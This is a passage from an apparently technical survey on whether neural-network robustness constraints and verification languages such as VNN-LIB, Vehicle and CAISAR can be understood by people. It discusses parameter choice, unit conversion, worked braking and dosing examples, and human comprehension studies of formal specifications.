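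Training with too large an ε can also make the network worse. Some images altered with ε = 0.3 changed people's answers. On these images, an ordinary network agreed with the new answer 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of 0.3 never did. There were few such images, but agreement with people also fell steadily across a series of networks trained with increasing ε.

### Would a better distance help?

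The ball could use a distance closer to human vision than pixel distance is, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as finding a perfect classifier. Under a perfect distance, every image with the same label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label. With such a distance, anyone could classify digits perfectly from one labelled example of each, by choosing the label of the closest example. With any other distance, some images have no ε that works, because a ball small enough to exclude other digits also excludes harmless changes.

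An imperfect distance could still be useful, but the common ones match human perception poorly. Sen and colleagues asked people to strengthen a change to a photograph until they could just see it, and analysed the answers of the 42 who passed their attention checks. One change to a photograph of a cat altered the red values of 288 random pixels, and another altered those of 288 pixels around the eyes. On a scale of 0 to 255, the median strength at which people noticed the change was 62 for the random pixels and 37 for the pixels around the eyes. Standard pixel distances, such as Euclidean distance and the largest single change, do not depend on where the changed pixels are, so they cannot explain this difference.

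Sen and colleagues also rejected three alternatives, including structural similarity, which scores how closely two images match in brightness, contrast and local patterns, with 1 meaning identical. Sharif and colleagues give an example of its failure in which two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it scored only 0.77. The score has a more complicated formula than pixel distance, but a ball based on it would be no easier to interpret.

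People seem to agree on how similar images are. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants picked the images closest to an original, and their rankings were consistent with one another but differed from a ranking by total pixel change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) concludes that no single pixel distance explains human judgements of similarity.

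The similarity measured in these studies may also be a stricter requirement than a designer needs. A person can notice a smudge on a 7 and still read it as a 7. For a digit classifier, the relevant limit is the point where people's answers change, which may be well beyond the point where they first see a difference.

### Setting the limit by what people tolerate

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measure that limit directly. Their requirement is that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the network's either. In a simplified notation, one version is:

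accuracy of f on altered images with V(x̂, x) ≤ t ≥ accuracy of f on the original images

V measures how much an alteration visually degrades the image. It is 0 if the alteration is invisible according to one published measure of image quality, or improves the image according to another. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the second measure's rating.

To find t, the researchers showed about 2,000 people images, each for a fifth of a second, and asked whether each image contained a car. They tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise. For each kind they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. They then set t at the amount of visual change where people's accuracy fell significantly.

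This requirement has a more complicated formula than CR, with an accuracy measure, two sets of images, a score built from two other scores, and a separate threshold for each kind of change. But one sentence can explain its purpose, and a road-safety expert could judge whether that purpose is right. The study's participants judged images, not requirements, so the study doesn't show whether readers find this requirement easier to understand than CR.

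The thresholds are hard to interpret on their own. For frost, t is 0.84 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 0.61 on the smaller, blurrier images of CIFAR-10, but nobody can picture a visual change of either size. Each threshold has meaning because an experiment connects it to what people can still recognise, and that connection is lost if a designer copies the threshold to another set of images. The threshold also depends on the size of the experiment, since with more participants a smaller drop in accuracy becomes statistically significant.

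This requirement has a plainer meaning than CR but gives a weaker guarantee. CR covers every image in a ball, while this requirement compares averages, which Hu and colleagues estimate by sampling. In one of their worked examples, a network passes because it correctly labels a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones. Even so, none of the 13 networks they tried met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some came close. ResNet50, a well-known network, was 99.53% accurate on the originals and 99.08% accurate under noise.

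A designer could put the same score into CR:

∀x: V(x̂, x) ≤ t ⇒ arg max f(x) = y

But t comes from people's average performance on randomly altered images, so the worst image within the limit might still mislead people, as with pixel balls. A verifier would also have to reason about V, whereas most benchmarks for verifiers give each input number its own upper and lower limit.

### δ and the scale of the output

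δ is measured in the same units as the network's output, so the same value can be strict for one network and have no effect on another. On the clamped scores that Casadio and colleagues used, a δ of 10 is a twentieth of the full range. If a designer uses that δ for a network that outputs probabilities, the network always satisfies SR, because no probability can change by more than 1.

When SR is applied to raw scores, how strict a δ of 10 is also depends on the margin between the two highest scores. The highest score may fall by 10 while the next highest rises by 10, so SR guarantees that the network's answer stays the same only if the original margin is above 20. A designer who doesn't know the typical margin can't tell whether a δ of 10 is strict enough to keep the answer from changing.

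For the braking controller, a brake engineer can choose δ by working backwards from a consequence such as stopping distance. If deceleration is proportional to brake pressure, a drop of 5 percentage points in pressure makes the stopping distance a seventh longer when braking at 40%, but only a fifteenth longer at 80%. A single δ is easy to interpret here, but it may be too loose for gentle braking or needlessly tight for hard braking.

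### η and what a probability means

η looks like the most familiar of the four numbers, since 0.52 reads as "52% sure". The value itself has a logical origin. It is just above 0.5, the point beyond which SCR guarantees the right label, and it has nothing to do with how costly a mistake is.

The bigger difficulty is that softmax makes the ten outputs add up to 1 without making them accurate as probabilities. Suppose the raw score for 7 leads every other score by at least m throughout the ball. Then the probability of 7 is at least

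1 / (1 + 9e⁻ᵐ)

With m at 1, this guarantees only 23%. If an engineer multiplies all the raw scores by 5, the lead becomes at least 5 and the guarantee rises to 94%. The network still labels every image as it did before, so it is no better at recognising digits, but it now satisfies SCR with η at 0.9.

If the engineer instead divides the scores by a large enough number, the labels again stay the same, but all ten probabilities stay close to 0.1 on every image, so the network satisfies SR with δ at 0.05. For a classifier, then, η and δ don't mean much unless the probabilities do. Ideally the probabilities would be calibrated, meaning that when the network gives a label 80% probability, it is right about 80% of the time. But a network that is calibrated on ordinary images isn't guaranteed to be calibrated on altered ones.

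It is more practical to set η according to what happens to uncertain answers. If a mail-sorting machine sends every letter it reads with less than 80% confidence to a clerk, an η of 0.8 means that no change within ε will send a given letter to the clerk or to the wrong town. Reusing 0.52 for this machine would allow changes that send many correctly read letters to the clerk.

### L for digits and for brakes

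For the digit classifier, if both distances are measured by the largest single change, an L of 2 means that changing each pixel by at most 0.1 changes each probability by at most 0.2. Choosing L is hard because a designer would need to know how fast the probability of a 3 should fall as its pixels change. Changing a few dozen pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, in which case the probability should fall quickly, or add harmless specks, in which case it should hardly fall. Both changes can have the same pixel distance, so no single rate suits both.

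The meaning of L also depends on the distance measure. If all 784 pixels change by 0.1, the largest change is 0.1 but the Euclidean distance is 2.8. With L at 2, the limit on the change in probabilities is 0.2 under the first measure and 5.6 under the second, which is more than probabilities can change. A designer also cannot safely copy the L of 10 that Casadio and colleagues used on raw scores. When applied to probabilities with ε at 0.1, that value allows any change at the edge of the ball.

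For the braking controller, an L of 4 is 4 percentage points of brake pressure per metre. If the sensor is wrong by 0.5 metres, the brake command shifts by at most

4 points per metre × 0.5 metres = 2 points

This holds when the centre of the ball is the true distance, so the engineer needs the constraint around every distance that matters.

Physical units also help the engineer choose L. If the sensor can be wrong by half a metre and a variation of 2 points is harmless, L should be at most 4. But if the brakes should be off at 30 metres and fully on at 5 metres, the pressure has to rise by 100 points over 25 metres, an average of 4 points per metre, so L must also be at least 4. Only a controller that raises the pressure in a straight line between those distances meets both requirements. An engineer who wants more freedom could begin braking at 45 metres, which lowers the average to 2.5,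 or buy a better sensor. With ε, δ and L all in physical units, the engineer can spot a conflict like this before training a network.

Physical inputs are not enough to make parameter values meaningful if the numbers lose their units. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, trained a controller for a small drone on inputs rescaled to between 0 and 1. They wanted to verify LR but couldn't express it in their tools, so they checked whether the output changed by at most L/ε within the ball. LR implies a limit of L × ε, as in the braking calculation. With ε at 0.001 and L at 0.00001, two of the values they used, the limit they verified is 0.01, a million times the limit LR implies.

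Kessler and colleagues say that their version is weaker than LR, but the size of the gap is hard to see when the numbers have no units. For the braking controller, dividing 4 points per metre by 0.5 metres gives 8 points per square metre, and an engineer would notice at once that this is not a brake pressure.

Another parameter in the same study remained meaningful. Kessler and colleagues required the controller to pitch the drone down whenever it was more than a certain distance above its planned path. The researchers were aiming for a distance of about 2, but the verifier could prove this property only for distances of at least 46 for the original network and 30 for one trained to be more robust. They could see straight away that these guarantees were too loose to be useful, whereas the usefulness of the guarantees involving L cannot be judged from the verified values of L.

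Several physical inputs make L harder to interpret even with the units intact. Suppose the braking controller also receives the car's speed. A single distance over both inputs requires an exchange rate between metres and metres per second, which no brake engineer has. Giving each input its own limit avoids this:

|f(x) − f(x̂)| ≤ 4 × (change in distance) + 3 × (change in speed)

This constraint is more complex than LR, with one more parameter, but it is probably easier to interpret because the engineer can judge each number separately, as 4 points per metre and 3 points per metre per second.

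LR's low rating therefore depends heavily on the domain. It seems right for digits, but much of the difficulty there comes from pixel distance. Pixel distance also makes ε hard to set, so CR's high rating is too generous for digits. For a controller with one physical input and one physical output, L is about as easy to interpret as δ, so LR should be rated at least "medium", like SR.

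## Writing the constraint in a form its readers can check

Units help only if they appear in the text the reader checks. Verifiers usually take a different version of the constraint as input, in which one line of mathematics can become thousands of lines and measurements in metres are rescaled to numbers between 0 and 1. The choice of notation can therefore make a constraint unreadable without making it stronger.

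### From one line to a couple of thousand

VNN-LIB is the standard text format for telling a verifier which inputs and outputs to look for. A separate file contains the network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* compares the one-line formula for SR with its VNN-LIB version for a set of digit images, which takes a couple of thousand lines.

CR has the same problem, and a single pixel shows where the lines come from. Suppose the image is a 7, ε is 0.1 and one pixel has a brightness of 0.5. In version 1.0 of the format, the limits on that pixel look like this:

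```
(assert (>= X401 0.4))
(assert (<= X401 0.6))
```

X401 is one of 784 pixels, and each pixel needs two limits, which makes 1,568 in all. None of them contains ε or the original brightness of 0.5. To find ε, a reader has to halve the gap between each pair of limits and check that the answer is always the same. This method fails for a black pixel if the designer has ruled out negative brightness, because the pixel's limits are then 0 and 0.1.

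A VNN-LIB specification needs many lines because the language can't constrain a whole image at once, or define a condition and reuse it by name. It also can't refer to a dataset, so a designer who wants CR around 500 images needs 500 sets of limits with the pixel values copied in.

The designer also has to write the opposite of the constraint, because a query describes a counterexample. For CR, that is an image on which at least one of the other nine digits scores as high as 7, or higher:

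```
(assert (or (>= Y0 Y7) (>= Y1 Y7) ... (>= Y9 Y7)))
```

A designer who negates the comparisons but forgets to turn "and" into "or" asks the verifier for an image on which all nine other digits score at least as high as 7. If 7 never has the lowest score, the verifier finds no such image. The designer then concludes that CR holds, even if the network reads one of the images as a 1.

### What version 2.0 changes

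Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format in December 2025 (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the format's grammar and gives every query an exact mathematical meaning, which version 1.0 lacked.

Some of the changes help readers. A query now begins by declaring the names and dimensions of the network's inputs and outputs, whereas readers of version 1.0 had to know that X meant input and Y meant output. A query can also refer to two copies of the same network, as global robustness requires. Engineers used to merge the copies into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. Many verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, although computers round them. A designer who accepts this now has to write "real" as the number type, so a reader can see that the proof ignores rounding.

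But the query for a digit is no shorter. Each comparison still involves individual numbers, the grammar has no named conditions, and the query still describes a counterexample. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) note in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* that the number of assertions necessarily grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They let people write in another language and leave VNN-LIB to programs.

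### Named conditions in Vehicle and CAISAR

Vehicle and CAISAR are two such languages. A designer states the constraint once, and a compiler translates it into queries for verifiers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* gives extracts in both for MNIST digits. Although the paper's one-line formula is SR, the extracts express CR. The core of the Vehicle extract looks like this, with some names changed and small errors corrected:

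```
validImage x = forall i j . 0 <= x ! i ! j <= 1

withinEpsilon c = forall i j . -epsilon <= c ! i ! j <= epsilon

advises x label = forall j . j != label =>
    network x ! label > network x ! j

robust image label = forall change .
    withinEpsilon change and validImage (image + change)
    => advises (image + change) label

robustness = foreach i . robust (images ! i) (labels ! i)
```

The first line defines a valid image: for every row i and column j, the brightness of the pixel there is between 0 and 1. "withinEpsilon" describes a change in which no pixel moves by more than ε. "advises" defines what it means for the network to give an image a label, which is that the label's score is higher than the score of every other digit j. (Here "forall" and => are the ∀ and ⇒ of the earlier formulas, and != means "is not equal to".)

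"robust" combines these definitions. It requires that, for every change, if the change is within ε and the changed image is valid, the network gives that image the right label. The last line applies "robust" to each image in a dataset and its label, giving one result per image. The designer supplies the network, the dataset and ε separately when compiling.

The definitions also specify details that the one-line formula for CR leaves out. "validImage" excludes images with negative brightness, which the ball includes. A tie between 7 and 9 counts as a failure, because the score for 7 has to be strictly higher.

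CAISAR's extract has the same structure and is written in a language based on WhyML, which programmers already use to prove properties of software. The extract reads the network and the dataset from named files and sets ε to 0.01 in the text. Vehicle makes the dimensions part of the definition of an image, so its compiler rejects an image of the wrong size. CAISAR's constraint instead includes a condition that the changed image is as long as the original, which people also have to read.

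Vehicle's compiler also negates "forall" automatically, so the designer never has to describe a counterexample. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey found that the time to compile a robustness constraint grew in proportion to the number of inputs, which they varied from 100 to 6,000. They also compiled the ten requirements of an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark into 42 queries in about half a second.

### The embedding gap

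Named conditions don't help much if readers can't tell what the numbers inside them stand for. The embedding gap is the difference between the quantities an expert reasons about and the vectors of normalised numbers a verifier handles. If the braking controller's network receives distances divided by 200 metres, the interval from 19.5 to 20.5 metres becomes 0.0975 to 0.1025. If engineers later retrain the network with distances divided by 250 metres but forget to update the query, the same numbers stand for 24.4 to 25.6 metres, and the verifier may prove a true statement about the wrong distances.

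The conversion can allow values that some quantities cannot actually take. For example, the network may receive the state of an on/off switch as 1 or 0. Designers usually let the verifier consider every value between 0 and 1, because restricting it to those two makes verification much slower. The verifier can then report a counterexample in which the switch is at 0.97.

Vehicle lets the designer include the conversion in the constraint. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a car driving in a crosswind along a straight road 6 metres wide. A neural network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line and changes the car's sideways speed. From one time step to the next, the wind can shift the car's speed by at most 1 metre per step, and each sensor reading is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The car must never leave the road.

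If c is the current reading, p the previous one and a the network's output, the requirement for the network is:

|a + 2c − p| < 1.25 whenever |c| ≤ 3.25 and |p| ≤ 3.25

An expert can work out where 1.25 comes from. Adding the last movement, c − p, to the current reading gives 2c − p, a prediction of where the car will be if it keeps drifting at the same rate. Steering changes this to a + 2c − p. The wind can add up to 1 metre. Sensor errors can add up to 0.75 metres, because the current reading counts twice and the previous one once. The car therefore stays less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres from the centre, which is half the width of the road.

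A function called "normalise" converts each reading in metres to a network input by adding 4 and dividing by 8, so readings from −4 to 4 become numbers from 0 to 1. Vehicle's compiler solves for the reading, which is 8c′ − 4 for a network input of c′, and substitutes this expression throughout the constraint. The table shows the effect.

| | As the expert reads it | In the network's numbers |
|---|---|---|
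| Each reading | From −3.25 to 3.25 metres | From 0.09375 to 0.90625 |
| Requirement | −1.25 < a + 2c − p < 1.25 | 2.75 < a + 16c′ − 8p′ < 5.25 |

The two forms are equivalent, but nobody who knows roads would recognise 0.90625 as the edge of the road plus the sensor error.

The compiler can do this only for conversions it can invert, so if its equation solver handles only linear equations, the designer can use only linear conversions. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, who develop Vehicle, write that constraints in CAISAR cannot in general include normalisation. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, whose authors include developers of both languages, likewise credits only Vehicle with addressing the embedding gap.

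The car's requirement limits the network's output rather than how much the output changes, so it is not a robustness constraint. But a designer could state SR for the braking controller in the same way, in metres and percentage points.

A verifier can prove that the network meets its requirement, but not that the car stays on the road indefinitely, which depends on many rounds of wind and steering. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, which checks a proof that a person has written. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result in Agda and three other theorem provers, using one Vehicle specification for all four.

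### A controller for antibiotic doses

The antibiotic vancomycin can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high, and fail to cure the infection if it is too low. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated patients to choose a dose every 12 hours based on the drug's concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

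Their Vehicle specification gives the range of patients in clinical units, with ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kilograms, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and similar limits on the other inputs. A doctor who has never seen a neural network can tell that it does not cover a patient who weighs 105 kilograms. This would not be apparent in the normalised version, where each number is shifted by an average and divided by a standard deviation.

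Sirman and colleagues divided the work between Vehicle, the verifier Marabou and Rocq, another theorem prover:

| Claim | Checked with |
|---|---|
| The constants describing the drug and the patient are valid, for example positive | Vehicle |
| If the concentration is at most 99% of the safe limit, the dose keeps it below the limit | Marabou |
| If the concentration is in the last 1% below the limit, the dose is negligible | Marabou |
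| The dose is always above zero | Marabou |
| If the network meets these requirements, the concentration never exceeds the limit, however many doses it gives | Rocq |

The division is necessary because Marabou can check only linear conditions on a single decision, but the drug's rise and decay are nonlinear and treatment involves many decisions. Each patient's constants are set at compile time, so the verifier has to run again for a patient with different constants.

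All the claims about the network concern overdosing, so a network that always gave doses too small to cure anyone would satisfy them all. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they aimed to show that the proof was possible.

### How readable text can still mislead

The constraint a verifier checks may differ slightly from the one people read. Sirman and colleagues originally required the concentration to stay at or below the safe limit. A counterexample would be a concentration strictly above it, but Marabou can't handle strict inequalities, so the translated query searched for concentrations at or above the limit. They call this unsound, though it can produce false counterexamples but can't hide real ones. It also makes the constraint impossible to prove, because a patient exactly at the limit counts as a violation even when the network correctly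 gives no drug.

They therefore replaced the original requirement with separate requirements for the first 99% and the last 1%, and proved in Rocq that these are sufficient. The 99% boundary and the definition of a negligible dose are there because of the verifier. A doctor now has more to read, some of which has no medical meaning.

Readers have to trust other steps in the translation. Vehicle passes Marabou's results to Rocq, which accepts them as axioms, so a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the whole proof. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey argue that each step of their compiler preserves the meaning of the constraint, but leave a full formal proof to future work. CAISAR 2.0 can handle several networks at once by building parts of the constraint into a network file it generates, so someone who inspects only the resulting query would miss those parts.

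Readers can misunderstand a constraint even when the translation is perfect, because they may assume what a name means instead of reading its definition. If someone changes > to >= in "advises", a network that gives all ten digits the same score on every image satisfies "robust", even though the definition of "robust" looks the same. The definition of "validImage" can cause a similar failure if the dataset stores brightness from 0 to 255 rather than from 0 to 1. Digit images then have pixels far above 1, so no changed image is valid and every network passes. CAISAR's extract uses "advises" without defining it, so its readers would have to look elsewhere to find either problem.

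The vancomycin proof contains a subtler example. Its "total concentration" adds up the effects of the controller's doses but leaves out any drug already in the patient's blood at the start. That drug influences only the first dose. The proof could probably be extended to include it, but the theorem as stated does not limit everything a doctor would understand by "total concentration".

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt and colleagues write that domain experts who know nothing about machine learning can read and check specifications like these. They infer this from the language's design, which uses familiar units and names, not from tests with such experts. Errors in the published examples give some reason for caution. The original Vehicle extract for digits defines "robust" but then uses "robustAround", and swaps the image and the label in two places. The listing for the car defines "currentPosition"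 but then uses "currentSensor". The vancomycin paper reverses the two cases when explaining how to round two constants safely, although the specification has them right. Vehicle's compiler would reject the wrong names and the swapped items, but it cannot detect a wrong limit or a missing condition.

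## Testing whether people understand the constraint

A compiler can't detect every mistake in a constraint, so people have to find the rest by reading it. The experiments described below tested people on temporal logic, decision rules and fairness rules, but not on robustness constraints. They can therefore suggest which mistakes readers of CR, SR and LR might make, but not how common those mistakes would be.

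### Judging what a rule guarantees

Someone who approves a constraint has to decide whether every network that satisfies it would be acceptable. Siu and colleagues gave 62 participants a similar problem in a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. A formula restricted the routes blue could take. It was written in signal temporal logic, which can require something to happen within a stated number of steps. Participants had to decide whether blue would win on every route the formula allowed.

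Each person judged 30 cases, choosing one of three answers for each: the formula guarantees a win, no route satisfies the formula, or the formula allows a route that loses. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The formula guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%.

Participants approved formulas too readily. They were more often right than wrong about formulas that guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true for formulas that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. An auditor who reads LR this way would approve it after imagining one smooth braking controller that satisfies it, without looking for the controller whose pressure drops 9 points in 10 centimetres.

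The experiment also tested whether complexity makes formulas harder to understand. The formulas had 17 to 49 symbols and were two to four levels deep, and neither length nor depth significantly predicted whether people answered correctly. People made slightly more mistakes on the longer and deeper formulas, and Siu and colleagues think other, stronger influences may have hidden a real effect. But CR and LR differ much less in length than the formulas in the experiment did, with about 14 and 21 symbols. If LR is harder to understand than CR, its length is probably not the main reason.

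Participants saw some formulas in symbols, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. So unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem, and a designer shouldn't assume that people will understand LR if it is written in plain language.

People were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so a designer cannot rely on readers to know when they are wrong. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but their scores varied widely. Their confidence also did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

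Such tests seem to be rare in this field. Of the 25 papers in Siu and colleagues' audit of interpretability claims, three cited social science research to support their approach, and none built that research into its method.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), a follow-up by Siu and colleagues led by Isabelle Hurley, tried to improve people's judgement. It gave 55 people ten formulas each. One group only had to answer, while the other two first had to draw routes that supported their answer, either three winning routes to call a formula valid or one losing route to call it invalid. One of these two groups was also told whether each route satisfied the formula.

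Average accuracy in the follow-up was 65%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. That figure isn't directly comparable with the original 45%, because people chose between two answers instead of three, so random guessing would score 50% rather than 33%.

The follow-up was also too small to rule out a useful benefit from drawing routes. With about 18 people in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points, it could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. The scoring may have penalised the feedback group, whose members could give up and guess after three failed attempts but got no credit for a correct guess.

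One losing route that satisfies a formula proves that the formula isn't valid, even if three winning routes also satisfy it. A reader checking LR is therefore better off looking for an unacceptable controller that satisfies it than collecting acceptable ones.

### How people misread formulas

To fix a constraint that people misunderstand, a designer needs to know what they think it means. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) looked for common misreadings of linear temporal logic (LTL). They started this work after two of them attended a talk where a robotics researcher made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

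The participants were three classes of students and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. The questions in the later rounds were about simple objects such as a panel of red, green and blue lights. For some questions, participants had to translate a formula into English, and for others they had to write a formula that matched an English sentence.

Writing formulas was harder than reading them. In the two later classes, students got 23% and 24% of the translations into English wrong, and 47% of the translations into LTL. The researchers got 15% of the translations into English wrong and 28% of those into LTL. If this carries over to robustness constraints, the designer's formula needs checking at least as much as the auditor's understanding of it.

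In LTL, "Red until Green" means that the green light eventually comes on and the red light stays on until then. A common mistake was to think the formula also allowed red to stay on forever without green ever coming on. Half of the 57 students in one class made this mistake when translating into English, as did 9 of the 11 in another.

Other mistakes were about which time steps a formula applies to. "If Red is on, Red is on three steps later" applies only to the first step unless the formula also contains "always", but some readers assumed the "always" was there. When people wrote formulas themselves, leaving out "always" was the most common error, and it appeared in at least one answer to every question.

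People could easily make the same mistakes with robustness constraints. A reader might think that CR around one image of a 7 covers every image of a 7. A designer might write SR for a reading of 20 metres but intend it to hold at every distance.

The English sentences were also ambiguous. Greenman and colleagues used "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is on now or later, but some students reasonably took it to mean that the light is off now and comes on later. The sentence "the brake pressure changes by no more than 5 points" has a similar ambiguity. It could mean that every reading in the ball is within 5 points of the reading at 20 metres, as SR requires, or that any two readings in the ball are within 5 points of each other.

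Names can also mislead. One class used a version of LTL in which the operator for the next step was called "after". Some students misunderstood the word, so Greenman and colleagues changed it to "next_state" for the following class, which seems to have helped. A designer who writes a constraint in Vehicle could likewise test whether people misunderstand names such as "withinEpsilon".

An English translation doesn't always show whether someone has understood a formula. A student can translate "Red until Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" without knowing whether the formula holds if green never comes on. Greenman and colleagues therefore added questions that asked whether a given sequence of lights satisfied the formula. A test of whether people understand LR needs such questions for the same reason.

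The answers to these questions also showed some sign of the tendency to approve. Siu and colleagues reanalysed them by group and by whether the sequence satisfied the formula. People were right significantly more often than wrong in every case except one, in which the sequences violated the formula.

Greenman and colleagues want to turn their findings into a concept inventory, a multiple-choice test in which each wrong answer matches a known misunderstanding. For example, if some children think × means addition, a question about 4 × 3 should offer 7 as an answer. This lets a teacher identify a child's misunderstanding without an interview. Some people still choose a wrong answer by accident, so in the last round the researchers asked 11 students to explain their reasoning aloud.

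### Why a new concept may matter more than length

LR has no more parameters than SR, but it adds the concept of a rate relating two distances. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared the effects of adding new concepts to an explanation and making it longer. They recruited 900 people online to use sets of rules about imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on existing knowledge. Half of the participants had rules about the aliens' food and half about their medicines. A typical food rule recommended certain ingredients if the alien was calm, or if it was nodding and the weather was sunny.

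Some versions defined a new concept by naming a combination of conditions. Each extra concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra line added about 1 second. The effect of concepts was statistically significant for both food and medicines. After correction for the number of tests, the effect of lines was significant only for medicines, according to the paper's table, although its text has food instead.

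This somewhat supports the argument that LR is harder because of what L means, not because its formula is longer. But the experiment measured the effect of defining more combinations of conditions, which are easier to grasp than a rate of change between two unfamiliar distances. A six-second delay also matters little when someone is approving a braking controller.

None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy, but the design made such an effect hard to detect. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could compensate for harder rules by taking longer. They also excluded 533 of the 900 participants, nearly all for failing the practice questions. The result therefore applies only to people who could already use rules like these, and extra complexity might have caused more mistakes among those excluded.

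However, naming conditions can slow readers down. People took about 8 seconds longer with food rules and 13 seconds longer with medicine rules when a combination of conditions had its own name and definition than when the rule spelled it out. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make rules harder to scan. In Vehicle, a reader similarly has to look up "validImage" and "advises" to understand "robust". Names can still be useful, since the alternative may be a file with thousands of lines, but in a short constraint it may be better to write the conditions out in full.

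The type of question affected accuracy more than the form of the rules did. People made more mistakes when they had to say whether a change to the alien's situation would affect a recommendation than when they had to choose a recommendation. In the experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer to the question about a change were about 0.24 times the odds for choosing a recommendation when the rules were about medicines, and about 0.18 times when they were about food. Robustness constraints are only about the effects of changes, so they may be hard to use even when the formula is short.

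### A stronger rule that wasn't the hardest

If logically stronger constraints are harder to understand, people should find a combination of two requirements harder than either requirement alone. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) partly tests this. In its main study, each of 349 people read one of four rules for fair hiring and answered nine questions about it. The rule called equalized odds combines the second and third rules in the table, so it is logically stronger than either.

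| Rule | What must be equal for men and women | Score relative to the first rule | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants who get an offer | – | 7 |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of unqualified applicants who get an offer | 5 points lower | 7 |
| Equal false negative rates | Share of qualified applicants who get no offer | 11 points lower | 4 |
| Equalized odds | Both of these shares | 8 points lower | 8 |

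People scored lowest on equal false negative rates, even though equalized odds includes that rule and adds another. It was the only rule whose score differed significantly from demographic parity's after correction. The 3-point gap between it and equalized odds is too small to show that equalized odds is easier to understand, but there is also no evidence that combining the rules made them harder.

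The comparison is also weakened by differences in the questions used to score each rule. Saha and colleagues checked whether people who did well on one question also tended to do well on the others, using Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. It was only 0.38 across all four rules, compared with 0.71 in an earlier study of demographic parity alone. They then removed questions that didn't fit well with the rest, separately for each rule. The score for equal false negative rates therefore comes from four questions and the score for equalized odds from eight, which may account for some of the difference between them.

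The wording of the hardest rule may also have caused problems. Several participants didn't see why qualified people were not getting offers, and Saha and colleagues think many became fixated on this. The rule could instead say that equal shares of qualified men and qualified women must get an offer. This is logically equivalent, because the shares with and without an offer add up to 1 in each group. The study did not test this wording, but it might make the rule easier to understand without weakening it.

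Verifier queries have a similar problem, because they describe inputs that break the constraint. A designer who shows readers a query should also show them the positive version and check whether they understand one better than the other.

Many participants did not apply the rule as written. Only half said they had used only the rule, and most of the others had combined it with their own ideas about fairness. This could be especially a problem with domain experts. A brake engineer asked whether SR allows a certain pressure may instead answer whether that pressure is safe.

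### Why ratings are not enough

Readers' own reports of whether they understand a constraint may be unreliable, although collecting them is quicker than testing. In Saha and colleagues' main study, people's confidence that they could apply the rule was unrelated to their score. The two were related in the earlier study, so self-ratings are sometimes useful, but a designer can't know in advance whether to trust them.

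In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) evaluated a program of the same name that uses a language model to write specifications for C code. They asked 17 students with relevant training to rate specifications for 14 functions, written by SpecSyn, three other programs and human authors. The students rated, from 1 to 5, how much the specifications helped them understand the code and how well the specifications captured what it was meant to do.

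SpecSyn scored 3.78 for aiding understanding and 4.07 for capturing the code's purpose. SpecGen, a competing program, scored 4.05 and 3.92, and the human authors scored 3.99 and 3.95. None of the differences between the three was statistically significant.

The study's automatic checks make the students' ratings look less reassuring. When both programs used GPT-5, 97% of SpecSyn's specifications were correct, compared with 83% of SpecGen's, but the students' ratings showed no clear difference between the two. The checks covered far more code than the 14 functions the students saw, so the specifications they rated may have been more similar in quality. But the study never asked the students to find a mistake or predict what a specification allowed, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

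Specifications that left out too much did get low ratings. AutoSpec, the program whose specifications covered the least of what the human authors had written, scored only about 1.6 on both questions. In this setting, people seemed to find weak specifications less helpful for understanding the code. Ratings can therefore help a designer find out what readers want, as long as the designer tests comprehension separately.

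### A comprehension test for CR, SR and LR

A designer could test the claimed trade-off by giving readers specific cases and asking whether the constraint allows them. For example, given an image of a 7, a digit classifier might assign a probability of 48% to 7, 46% to 9, and 6% to the other eight digits combined.

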